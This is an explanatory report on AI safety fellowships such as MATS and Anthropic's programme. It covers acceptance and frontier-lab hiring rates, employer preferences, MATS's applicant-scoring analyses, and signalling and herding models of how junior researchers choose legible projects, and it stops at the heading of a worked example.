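# AI safety fellowships, hiring by frontier labs, and how junior researchers choose projects

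## What are AI safety fellowships, and how many fellows join frontier labs?

AI safety fellowships are programmes, usually two to six months long, in which newcomers do AI safety research under an experienced mentor. Most pay a stipend, and many accept people with no background in machine learning. Afterwards, some fellows start or resume a doctorate or work alone on a grant. Others join non-profit research groups or government institutes, and some take jobs at frontier labs, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models.

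Many fellows most want to work at a frontier lab. When MATS, the largest of these fellowships, followed up people who had stayed on for a four-month extension in 2024, it found that most had aimed for a job at one. That hope may influence which projects they choose. Fellows who plan to apply for jobs have an obvious reason to prefer legible projects, whose quality an outsider can judge quickly from output such as a paper, a benchmark or working code. Common examples are evaluations (evals), which test what an AI model can do or tends to do, especially where that could be dangerous, and work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active, hopefully interpretable, features. Conceptual research is harder for outsiders to judge. It mainly uses argument or mathematics to study what alignment (making an AI system's aims match what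 people intend) requires and why it might fail.

How much job prospects could influence such choices depends partly on how good those prospects are. Anthropic's fellowship is almost the only one for which public figures give a usable rate of hiring by a frontier lab.

### From application to job

MATS is the best-documented AI safety fellowship. It began in the winter of 2021–22 as ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, and the initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. Its head, Ryan Kidd, said in a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that he was one of about five people in the pilot.

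Applicants first fill in a general form and choose one or more tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory or policy. Those who pass then apply to streams, each of which is a group of fellows and projects under one mentor or mentor team. MATS's *Summer 2025* page compares this step to applying to PhD supervisors. Depending on the stream, applicants may have to complete an interview, work test, coding assessment or writing sample. Mentors then rank their applicants, and those near the top receive offers.

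The main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks, full-time, mostly in Berkeley or London. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. They also meet with a research manager, a MATS employee who helps them plan and get unstuck. About halfway through, they hand in a research plan. At the end, they present their results at a symposium, which in August 2025 had ten spotlight talks and a poster session covering every project.

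Fellows who show promise can then apply for a paid extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts MATS has accepted roughly 80 per cent of those who applied. In its call for the summer 2026 cohort, MATS said that about 75 per cent of all fellows continue, so for most people the fellowship lasts closer to a year than to ten weeks. Many fellows in the 2024 extension told MATS that it was often the only period in which they produced presentable work, and about three quarters of them published a paper, blog post or codebase.

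After that, a fellow applies for jobs like anybody else. MATS has held career fairs, but it does not place fellows in jobs. A fellow leaves with a finished project, a reference from a senior researcher and acquaintances in the field.

### The main programmes

Anthropic runs its own fellowship, which it announced as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025. It wanted every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. The fellowship now lasts four months. Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, the fellows choose among them, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, according to the company's call for the cohort that starts in January 2027. Fellows are not employees, but they receive $3,850 a week, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. MATS offered $5,000 a month in autumn 2026, plus housing, meals and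 travel.

OpenAI (2026) followed in April 2026 with the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, a pilot for external researchers whose priority areas include safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents. Fellows receive a stipend, computing resources and mentorship from OpenAI researchers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. The first cohort started on 14 September 2026 and runs until 5 February 2027, so it has no placement record yet.

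Astra, run by the Berkeley AI safety centre Constellation, pairs fellows with senior mentors in person for about five months. Its current round covers alignment, evaluations and the oversight of AI systems, among other topics, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. The same team at Constellation also supports Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellowships. In London, LASR Labs puts participants into teams of three or four, and each team writes an academic-style paper with a supervisor. Pivotal Research, also in London, gives about 25 fellows nine weeks with an external mentor and offers up to six months more for strong projects. SPAR matches people with mentors for part-time, remote research, and AI Safety Camp forms small part-time teams around a proposed project. SPAR, AI Safety Camp, MATS and Pivotal all publish their project lists, which Garg used in *AI safety research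 landscape through the lens of fellowships* to see which research directions the field favours.

*AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) found that the many smaller programmes tend to run once or twice a year with short application windows, and that most ask for neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. Not all newer programmes are for junior people. In November 2026, Anthropic took applications for a Residency for professors, technical founders and staff-level engineers, which pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

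### Competition for places

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that 15 per cent of 429 applicants got in, making a cohort of 63. Acceptance rates ranged from 2.6 to 33 per cent, depending on the mentor. Both funding and mentors' time limited the size of the cohort. MATS had cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which made room for about 18 more people, but 95 per cent of mentors said that one more fellow would have slowed their own projects.

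According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and 126 (5.7 per cent) received offers. A language model screened the applications first, leaving 1,991 applicants. A language model also scored their materials, and the 804 who passed could apply to particular streams. The streams invited 519 of them to a work test or interview and ranked 189. Two thirds of the ranked applicants received offers, and the other 63 went on a waiting list.

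So the number of applicants grew fivefold while the number of places about doubled. The fall in the acceptance rate from 15 to 5.7 per cent probably overstates how much harder it became for a serious candidate to get in, because applying used to take more effort. In winter 2023–24 most mentors included demanding questions and tasks in the application, and Rocket and colleagues acknowledged that this put some promising people off. MATS estimated that the autumn 2026 application took only one or two hours. In summer 2026, 126 of the 804 people who reached the streams received offers. That is 16 per cent, about the old rate, although these 804 had already passed two rounds of screening.

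The breakdown by track is of limited use because applicants could choose several tracks. Of the 1,683 people who chose the empirical track, 107 received offers (6.4 per cent), compared with 36 of the 687 who chose theory (5.2 per cent). But the offers listed under the five tracks add up to 186, while the real total was 126, so some of the 36 offers listed under theory may well have been for empirical streams.

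MATS has kept expanding. It now runs three cohorts a year, and its first autumn cohort finished on 4 December 2026.

### Where fellows go afterwards

The placement figures that programmes publish tend to combine three outcomes. The broadest is any work on AI safety, including a doctorate on a safety topic or independent research on a grant. The second is narrower: a job at an organisation devoted to safety, such as the non-profit Redwood Research or the UK AI Security Institute. The third is a job at a frontier lab, which may not involve safety work. Among the early alumni who told MATS that they worked on AI capabilities, one was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model, and another split their time at Anthropic between alignment and pretraining.

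MATS's 2024 survey measured the broadest outcome. Seventy-two alumni of the first four cohorts responded, 46 per cent of the total. Of these, 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment or on control (methods for keeping an AI system from doing harm even if its aims are bad), and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. The 49 per cent included people on the safety teams of frontier labs. When a reader asked for a separate figure for the labs, MATS replied that it was still researching where each person had gone.

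Alumni chose whether to answer, and those who have found a place in the field have more reason to respond than those who have given up, so the results may suffer from self-selection bias. If the 72 respondents were 46 per cent of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in all, and about 85 did not reply. The 49 per cent of respondents working on alignment or control amounts to 35 people. The true share of alumni doing such work could therefore be anywhere from 22 per cent, if none of the non-respondents were, to 76 per cent, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone does not narrow the range much.

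The figure MATS has used most in 2026 is higher, at about 80 per cent of alumni working directly in AI safety or security. MATS specified in a notice to a mailing list that this figure covers only alumni who graduated before 2025, which leaves out everyone from the large recent cohorts. It therefore does not apply to the total of 446 fellows that appears close to it in the call for the summer cohort.

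A dataset of 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS and Pivotal, gave the same rough figure of 80 per cent still in AI safety. Its compiler collected the profiles by hand from LinkedIn, used AI tools and personal judgement to decide who counted, and regarded the result as only a rough indication. The dataset covers perhaps a third to a half of the people who went through these programmes, and includes only those who mention the fellowship in public. It contains 218 people from MATS, fewer than half of the programme's 446 alumni. People who have left the field have less reason to keep a safety fellowship on their profile, so the 80 per cent figure is probably too high, as it would be in a survey. About 11 per cent of the alumni went on to a further fellowship. Most of those still in safety worked in the non-profit sector, which would mean that only a minority worked at frontier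 labs.

Other programmes report rates at least as high without saying how many people went to each kind of employer. LASR Labs states that 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Its examples include OpenAI's team for dangerous-capability evaluations, the EU's AI Act office and Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker. Constellation reports that over 80 per cent of Astra's first cohort are in full-time safety roles, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind along with non-profits and government institutes. Because the labs are named first, readers could greatly overestimate a fellow's chance of joining one.

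Only Anthropic's fellowship has a separate figure for how many fellows join a frontier lab. The often-repeated figure of 40 per cent hired full-time covers only the first cohort. Anthropic published it in December 2025 and said that 80 per cent of that cohort had produced papers, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025). If the cohort had the 10 to 15 members Anthropic had planned for, 40 per cent would be four to six people. In 2026, Anthropic reported that over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts had joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. It did not say how many fellows had finished by then. If 150 of the 200 or more participants had finished, over 50 had joined the staff. The rate has fallen only slightly as the programme has grown, and it is high enough for an applicant to treat the fellowship as a realistic way into Anthropic.

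The evidence for MATS is much thinner, and some of it suggests the opposite. Rocket and colleagues reported that mentors assessed 56 fellows at the end of the winter 2023–24 programme and judged that 41 per cent could get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team. Thirty-six fellows from this cohort went on to the extension, and MATS heard from 18 of them about five months after the extension ended. Eleven of the 18 were working full-time on AI safety, but the most common occupations were independent research (a third of respondents) and a PhD (22 per cent). Three had no paid work. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and had done so, although several had tried. One person joined a lab in a technical role outside safety.

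Eighteen people are too few to estimate a rate, and some of them may not have been among the fellows the mentors assessed, since the two groups were not identical. Still, the gap between what mentors thought fellows could do and what fellows obtained is wide. It may have narrowed since. In the January 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd described Anthropic's alignment science team as tripling in size each year, so the 2024 result is a poor guide to the current job market for fellows.

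A later MATS survey includes figures for how many alumni work at frontier labs, but they are not credible. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni responded, and MATS's analysis puts the share working at a frontier lab at between 50 and 100 per cent, depending on the cohort. The groups are tiny, the smallest having four members. In the most recent group, all 18 respondents are listed as working at a frontier lab and 94 per cent as working at an AI safety organisation, though they had only just moved from the summer 2025 programme into its extension. The most likely explanation seems to be an error in how the analysis coded the answers. MATS (2026) advises against treating the survey as unbiased, since engaged and successful alumni are more likely to respond, and suggests reading the results as an upper bound.

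### Why placement does not show cause

Even a complete count of where a programme's fellows went would not show how many of them owed their jobs to the fellowship, because programmes choose the strongest applicants they can find, and strong applicants have good prospects anyway. The effect is even harder to isolate for Anthropic's fellowship, because the same company selects the fellows, supervises them for months and then decides whom to hire. The published 35 per cent may include people whom Anthropic would have hired through an ordinary application, as well as people for whom the fellowship worked as a long interview, in which they could show an ability that a CV would have hidden, and it does not show how many there are of each.

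Rocket and colleagues asked the winter 2023–24 cohort how they would most likely have spent the season without MATS. More than a third expected to do independent alignment research anyway, 24 per cent without a mentor and 13 per cent with one. Another 21 per cent expected to work at a technology company on something unrelated to alignment. One fellow said they would probably have become a research engineer at an AI lab, but added that this might not have been realistic.

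Kidd has defended the programme by saying it exists more to speed up people already on their way into the field than to convert outsiders. He thinks its fellows should be compared with junior researchers who get a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. That is a reasonable standard, but a placement rate can't show whether the programme meets it, because it leaves out the comparison group. Kidd has also discussed the cleanest test, which would be to select a cohort of a hundred or more at random from the applicants and compare them with those not selected 6 to 18 months later. An easier check would be to follow the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list. Streams had ranked them too, so they should resemble the 126 who got offers more closely than the other applicants do.

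In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS asked those who had got past the first round of interviews for a job whether the programme had helped. Only 8 per cent said it had not. Forty-nine per cent credited it with better research or technical skills, and 38 per cent with "legible career capital", something on their record that an employer could recognise. One respondent wrote that the skills and the workshop paper from MATS had led directly to a job in alignment. Respondents cannot know what careers they would have had without the programme, so their answers are weak evidence of its effect, but they are better evidence of what people who have been through the hiring process think employers notice.

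## What do hiring teams and selection committees look for?

MATS has twice interviewed employers, who know better than alumni why one candidate is hired over another. In early 2024, safety teams at frontier labs mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly. In late 2025, employers said they relied most on having worked with a candidate, or on hearing from a trusted colleague who had, and gave published papers less weight.

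### The people labs wanted in 2024

For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, policy experts and others. Each interview lasted between 30 minutes and two hours. The published version gives a distilled consensus but not the number of people who held each view.

The study sorts people into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly, learn from each result and usually work on an existing agenda. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory with experiments and create new agendas. Most can also design and run experiments, and they use a theoretical model of the problem to decide which ones are worth running. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects. The labels are loose, and experienced researchers often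 fit more than one.

Safety teams at frontier labs prioritized Iterators, then Amplifiers. They had a long backlog of experiments and most wanted experienced Iterators with a strong machine learning background. Almost every job at a lab also required very good software engineering skills, because new staff had to navigate an enormous codebase.

Research organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators most. Most had a single Connector as founder, who needed people to carry out their ideas. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers most. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals within a few established directions to many speculative new agendas. Few organisations wanted another Connector unless that person had a strong record. When MATS asked one interviewee whether their organisation could use another person with big ideas, they said the ideas would have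 to be really good, because many people offering ideas did not have good ones.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disputed part of this in a comment on the study. The team's most important vacancy at the time was for managers, and the commenter thought research engineers also mattered more than the study suggested. yams replied that research engineers are close to the Iterator type, and that each manager lets a lab take on another five to ten Iterators. A lab could therefore value a manager more than any single Iterator and still need far more Iterators. Many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

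Another commenter compared asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The objection is fair, because an organisation with an agenda has little use for somebody who wants to start a different one, even if the field would benefit. The interviews are good evidence of which jobs existed in 2024, but much weaker evidence of which research was most needed.

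Outsiders can also recognise some of these types more easily than others. Yams and colleagues suggested that, of two postdocs who had spent the same time in academia, the one with substantially more papers or code contributions of similar quality was the better Iterator. The most widely accepted way to identify Connectors was through weeks of conversation with several experts. MATS concluded that it should weight its intake towards Iterators, partly because they are easier to identify, train and place in jobs, but added that judging Connectors by their short-term output would harm their development.

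### References and shared work

For the second study, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They came from frontier labs, non-profits, safety companies, think tanks and government bodies. MATS described the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, so it gives no figures for how heavily employers weigh each kind of evidence.

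Interviewees said that the field had too few senior people who could supervise others. Each could mentor only a few juniors before the quality fell, so organisations looked for people who needed little supervision. They had no room for hiring mistakes, so they considered having worked directly with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they trusted, far more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little, because professors tend to describe all their students as brilliant.

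A fellow with an excellent reference for an obscure project may well have better prospects than one with a paper on a popular topic and a lukewarm reference. A paper shows that a project produced a result, but it rarely shows how much help the first author needed or who decided what to try when an experiment failed. A colleague who watched the work can tell an employer about both.

The topic may still matter indirectly. A reference helps most when the employer knows the referee, so fellows have a reason to seek a mentor who works at a lab or has close contacts there. That mentor's interests then limit what the fellows can work on.

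Specific expertise can also help. The MATS interviews suggest that when labs need people to put safety methods into production, they mostly choose their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. Outsiders have a better chance at research jobs, where labs will consider fellows with specific expertise or a strong commitment to the mission. MATS's example of such expertise was evaluating large language models, one of the easiest areas for newcomers to produce legible projects in.

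MATS has an interest in these findings because it offers months of work under a senior researcher. But its interviewees also criticised fellowships, saying that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Some employers wanted longer periods of observation. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four to five times as many people. They also wanted mentors to complete a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering speed, communication, independence and research taste (the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing).

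Alumni put less weight on references. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Skills get less emphasis in the survey's written summary, although they come first in the table. Alumni may underrate references, since candidates seldom learn what a referee said about them or how much it mattered. But whether an employer contacts the referee may depend on the résumé.

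Employers still preferred Iterators in late 2025, although most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings still applied, MATS replied that labs now wanted people closer to a mix of the two types, or at least Iterators with exceptional research taste.

### Publication records

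At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, more than 60 per cent of fellows regarded their publication record as an obstacle to a successful career in AI safety research, according to Rocket and colleagues. This was the most common obstacle, followed by funding. In their own words, individual fellows also mentioned a lack of recommendation letters and senior contacts, uncertainty about what lab interviews test, and difficulty getting past a lab's initial résumé screen.

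Fewer winter fellows named their publication record at the end of the programme than at the start, whereas in the previous cohort, in summer 2023, the number had risen. Rocket and colleagues thought that the winter fellows had focused more deliberately on publishable projects instead of repeatedly changing direction. This suggests that some fellows chose projects with publication in mind, but the evidence is only a comparison of two cohorts, supported by staff impressions.

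The fellows' mentors did not think that being able to publish was enough to get a job at a lab. They thought that 77 per cent of fellows (43 of 56) could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, but that only 41 per cent were within reach of a lab safety job and 16 per cent could found a new research organisation. So at least 20 fellows were, in their mentors' opinion, good enough to publish at a top conference but unlikely to get a lab offer. These were only forecasts, and the number of vacancies may have influenced them as much as the fellows' abilities did.

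### What labs ask for

In their descriptions of fellowships and jobs, labs most emphasise the ability to build things and run experiments. Anthropic tells fellowship applicants that it cares much more about their ability to execute research than about their credentials, and that they don't need a PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers. A job description from early 2026 requires fluent Python, and Anthropic also looks for a strong technical background and the ability to implement ideas quickly and communicate clearly. It lists experience with empirical machine-learning projects, one of the programme's research areas and open-source work as advantages. The selection process starts with an application and a reference check, followed by technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion.

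OpenAI puts research ability, technical judgement and execution ahead of specific credentials when selecting for its Safety Fellowship, so an applicant can get in without a publication. It requires reference contacts and is especially interested in empirically grounded work. It expects each fellow to finish with a substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

Permanent jobs require more experience, mostly in engineering. In one advertisement for safety research, Anthropic asks for significant software, machine-learning or research engineering experience and some experience contributing to empirical AI research. It lists writing research papers only as an additional strength. For another alignment job, it asks for a track record of implementing machine-learning research and turning ideas into working code.

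In July 2026, Google DeepMind advertised for a research engineer on its AGI safety and alignment team, which works on severe risks from future AI systems. The advertisement, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), sets a minimum of three years' experience in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research, and lists safety research experience as preferred. Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the team was not looking for any one type of person. Wiblin's summary of an interview with Shah, who leads the team, describes rising demand for software engineering relative to machine-learning research, although conceptual ability and research taste still matter.

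Job advertisements show which abilities labs consider essential. Most require engineering experience, while knowledge of a particular safety topic is at most an advantage. Advertisements are a poor guide to who gets the job, though, because a lab can invite people without papers to apply and still choose those who have several.

Specialising in a popular topic can also backfire, because a team's priorities may change before a newcomer has finished the work. When Google DeepMind advertised for researchers to apply interpretability to systems in use, it said it had recently given research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority after disappointing results. Experience with SAEs would still have been relevant, but another SAE paper would probably have impressed that team less than a year earlier.

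### How MATS scored applicants in 2026

Until 2026, each MATS stream reviewed its own applicants. The language-model grading that decided who could apply to streams in summer 2026 was new, and for the empirical track it produced a single central score. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* gives the formula:

Score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

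Technical execution is weighted 50 per cent machine-learning engineering, 30 per cent software engineering and 20 per cent mathematics. Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matches the streams they want to join, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. MATS chose the weights by judgement, not from data on earlier fellows.

Suppose an applicant scores 80 for research skills and 70 each for technical execution and soft skills. The actual scores run from 0 to 4, but a 100-point scale simplifies the arithmetic. With directly relevant experience, the total is 40 + 24.5 + 10.5 = 75. With adjacent experience, it is 69. With distant experience, the research component falls from 40 to 24 and the total is 59. Even perfect scores for technical execution and soft skills would raise that last total only to 74, still below the total with directly relevant experience.

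This rewards people for having already worked on the topic they want to study. Experience in an obscure area counts in full towards a stream in that area, but a popular area usually has more streams where an applicant's experience is directly relevant. Somebody planning an early project mainly to get into a fellowship therefore has a reason to choose a popular area. The formula applied only to the empirical track, so it isn't evidence of how MATS judged applicants for theory.

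Streams mostly chose people with high scores. In MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, 29 per cent of the top fifth of empirical applicants received a ranking from at least one stream, compared with less than 1 per cent of the bottom fifth. MATS summarises the relationship with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.82 for all empirical applicants, but much of this relationship was automatic, because a low score usually prevented people from applying to streams at all. Among those who reached the streams, the AUC was 0.68, so the score was moderately useful but mentors often disagreed with it.

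To see what mentors valued, MATS also calculated which weights would have best predicted their choices. Research skills, adjusted for relevance, got a weight of 57 per cent, slightly more than the 50 per cent in the formula. Mathematics rose from 7 to 23 per cent, while machine-learning engineering fell from 17.5 per cent to zero. The zero weight is hard to reconcile with the labs' emphasis on engineering. Engineering ability may overlap too much with the other components for the calculation to separate them, and only 65 of the 480 applicants included were ranked. The new weights raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.71, an increase well within the margin of error.

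The value of relevant experience varied between research areas. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how strongly each quality was associated with being ranked, on a common scale where zero means no association. For interpretability streams, the figures were 1.16 for mathematics and 0.81 for relevant research skills. For streams testing dangerous capabilities, the figure for relevant research skills was only 0.10. Streams working on AI control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills, at just under 0.5 each. If these estimates are right, an earlier project in the same area helps applicants to interpretability streams much more than it helps applicants to streams testing dangerous capabilities. The estimates are rough, however, because each group of streams ranked only 41 to 60 people.

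The selection analysis dates from May 2026 and has no named author. Its written conclusions do not always match its tables, which are safer to rely on. For example, it describes mathematics as a strong disadvantage for applicants to control and oversight streams, but the figure in the table is small and positive.

MATS's public guidance describes similar qualities, though it gives no formula. MATS says the strongest applicants have credible references and a track record relevant to their chosen stream, and it advises applicants to make their skills visible by publishing blog posts and research findings. For the empirical track, it expects projects to end in "concrete artifacts" such as papers, evaluation suites or open-source tools. It also wants fellows to be able to explain how their work reduces the risks from advanced AI, not just whether it will make a successful publication.

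*My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes how one applicant interviewed with twelve mentors in 2024, before the central score existed, and received offers from five. The mentors were most interested in the applicant's work on a benchmark and on evaluations of AI autonomy, and asked little about a more conceptual survey paper on AI deception. The applicant concluded that machine-learning research close to a mentor's own interests counted for much more than other experience. The applicant was unusually successful, and warned that others might have had a different experience. Mentors working on theory might have asked about the survey paper first.

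### Whether the criteria identify good researchers

MATS began using CodeSignal, a standardised programming test, in winter 2023–24. At first it could afford to test only 20 to 32 per cent of each mentor's applicants. Forty per cent of accepted fellows had perfect scores, compared with 15 per cent of applicants, according to Rocket and colleagues. Some people with perfect scores did not get in.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares CodeSignal scores in three later cohorts with admission decisions and with mentors' ratings during the fellowship. The scores predicted admission fairly well (AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78) but did not predict mentors' ratings (correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, each based on 57 to 71 fellows).

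MATS took this as a strong reason to stop using the test to score applicants. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because only admitted applicants have ratings. Fellows who got in despite a low score probably had other strengths, which could hide a real benefit of coding ability. The ratings also don't separate a fellow's qualities well. Mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to rate them highly on the others, which MATS attributes to a halo effect. Even so, it is hard to see how the test helped MATS choose between good candidates if three cohorts show no clear positive relationship between scores and ratings.

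MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6 per cent of the 250 summer 2026 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2 per cent of the rest. The gap was much smaller for referees in the AI industry (10.2 against 8.3 per cent). But applicants with a referee at a safety organisation have usually worked in the field already, and mentors may have been responding to that experience more than to the reference.

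MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* uses an earlier cohort to check whether these applicants also do better once they are admitted. It compares 32 fellows who had a referee at a safety organisation with 54 who did not. Mentors rated the first group about a third of a point higher on a scale of roughly 1 to 10. Once MATS took its reviewers' scores into account, where the referee worked did not help predict the mentors' ratings. This does not contradict what employers said in the 2025 interviews, because the comparison covers only where referees worked, not what they wrote. MATS sends referees a form with its own questions, and the answers might be a better test.

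No combination of information from the application predicted mentors' ratings well. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the available information explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in three cohorts. The written summary gives the share as below 25 per cent, which is wrong for two of the three. The true shares may well be lower than those in the table, because each calculation included only 55 to 67 fellows and some of the apparent fit is probably chance.

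The most consistent useful signal was reviewers' score for an applicant's publication record. According to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, it helped predict both mentors' ratings and whether fellows published after the programme. The second result is unsurprising, since people who have published are likely to do so again. Still, these results give selection committees a reason to keep rewarding papers, and applicants a reason to want them, even if employers trust a colleague's opinion more.

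A high MATS score did not mean that an applicant would do well on a lab's own test. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that among 87 applicants who took a take-home test designed by Anthropic, the correlation between test results and MATS scores was only 0.05, with a margin of error from −0.17 to 0.26. Even the top of that range would be a weak relationship, though these applicants had already passed MATS's screening, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

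MATS has since put more weight on direct tests. For the winter 2027 cohort, empirical applicants complete one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill, and the coding assessment takes three to five hours. MATS also considers applicants' rankings of streams when deciding on offers.

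## Why would a newcomer choose a project that is easy to judge?

When candidates can choose to acquire evidence of a hidden ability, economists call that evidence a signal. A fellow's project is therefore both research and a signal.

Three economic models help explain how this could affect the choice of project. They describe job applicants and company managers, not researchers, and they differ in what they assume people know about their own ability.

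### Signals that cost weaker candidates more

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) treats hiring as an investment under uncertainty, because the employer does not know how productive an applicant will be and may not find out until some time after hiring them. The employer can see some traits that applicants cannot change, such as age, and others, such as education, that they can change by spending money, time or effort.

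Spence's argument depends on the signal costing able people less. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Acquiring *y* units of education costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else.

- Less productive workers don't bother with education if 2 − *y\** < 1, so *y\** must be above 1.
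- More productive workers get the education if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, so *y\** must be below 2.

If the employer sets the education threshold anywhere between 1 and 2, the two groups separate themselves. Each worker is then as productive as the employer expected, so the employer has no reason to change the threshold, even though education has made nobody more productive.

A benchmark or conference paper might signal a fellow's ability to employers, as education does for other job applicants. It works as a signal only if strong researchers can produce one with less time and effort than weak researchers.

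Signalling can also waste a lot of effort. An education threshold of 1.9 sorts workers no better than a threshold of 1.1, but the more productive workers have to get more education to meet it. If the two groups are the same size, everyone would be better off without signalling, because the employer would pay them all the average of 1.5. Spence also describes a stable outcome in which everyone gets the same education and the employer learns nothing from it. A first paper could similarly remain an informal entry requirement after it no longer helped employers distinguish between candidates.

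Unlike the education in this example, a safety project can be useful in itself. An evaluation that finds a dangerous capability is valuable even if its author only wanted a job. Proving that fellows choose projects for career reasons would not show that the projects are bad.

### Reputation when nobody knows who is able

Spence's workers know what education will cost them, so in effect they know which group they belong to. Many newcomers to research have little idea how good they will be. Holmström's model of career concerns, in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), fits them better. It assumes that neither the worker nor the employers know the worker's ability at first, and that everyone learns about it from the worker's output:

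output = ability + effort + chance

Employers can see a worker's output but not their effort, and they compete for workers, so pay depends on how able a worker seems. Workers therefore have a reason to try harder to look more able. Employers expect this and allow for it, so on average they judge ability correctly. But a worker who made less effort than employers expected would seem less able than they were, so every worker has to make the expected effort.

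How much reputation a worker gains from extra output depends on how large a part chance plays. When employers update their estimate of a worker's ability, they give new output a weight of

*V* / (*V* + *N*)

where *V* is the variance of ability (how widely it differs between workers) and *N* is the variance of chance. If the two are equal, one extra unit of output raises the estimate by half a unit. If chance varies four times as much as ability, it raises the estimate by only a fifth of a unit. Effort on a legible project should therefore do more for a newcomer's reputation than the same effort on a project whose result employers can barely interpret.

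The incentive is strongest early in a career, because one result can change employers' opinion of a newcomer considerably but hardly affects their opinion of somebody with a long record. Heinsalu's *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (2018) corrected some mathematical errors in the model and found that the results remained qualitatively the same.

### Hiding in a crowd

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) argues that people may also make similar choices to protect their reputations. Managers may copy one another's investments for this reason, ignoring useful information of their own.

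In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each has some private information about whether the investment will pay off. That information is useful if the manager is smart and noise if the manager is dumb, but nobody, including the managers, knows who is smart. Employers judge both managers by their decisions and by how the investment turns out. The managers care only about that judgement, not about the profits.

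Scharfstein and Stein also assume that smart managers tend to receive the same information and so make the same mistakes. If both managers make the same bad investment, employers may blame an event that would have misled anyone competent, but a manager who fails alone has no such excuse. The second manager may therefore copy the first, even with information that favors a different choice.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may copy each other even without this last assumption. Suppose everyone initially gives an investment a 55 per cent chance of success (an invented figure). The first manager gets good news and invests. The second gets equally reliable bad news. The two cancel out, leaving the chance at 55 per cent, so the second manager is still more likely to look right by investing.

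A fellow who behaved like these managers would join a popular research area because failure there would look ordinary. They would want to avoid a project that reveals ability, such as a benchmark with a clear score, because it would expose weak work.

Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, make the same distinction between managers who "hide in the herd" so that nobody can evaluate them and managers who "ride the herd" to prove their quality. They describe a model by the economist Jeffrey Zwiebel in which employers compare managers, and the comparison is more accurate when many managers use the same technology. A skilled manager may then prefer the common technology to a better one that nobody else uses. Work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could attract able newcomers for the same reason, since an employer who has read many similar papers can more easily recognise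 a good one.

The popularity of a research area does not show why people join it. Interest in an unpopular problem with a clear measure of success would be better evidence of fellows' motives, because such a problem should appeal to those who want to show their ability but not to those who want to avoid standing out.

### A worked example

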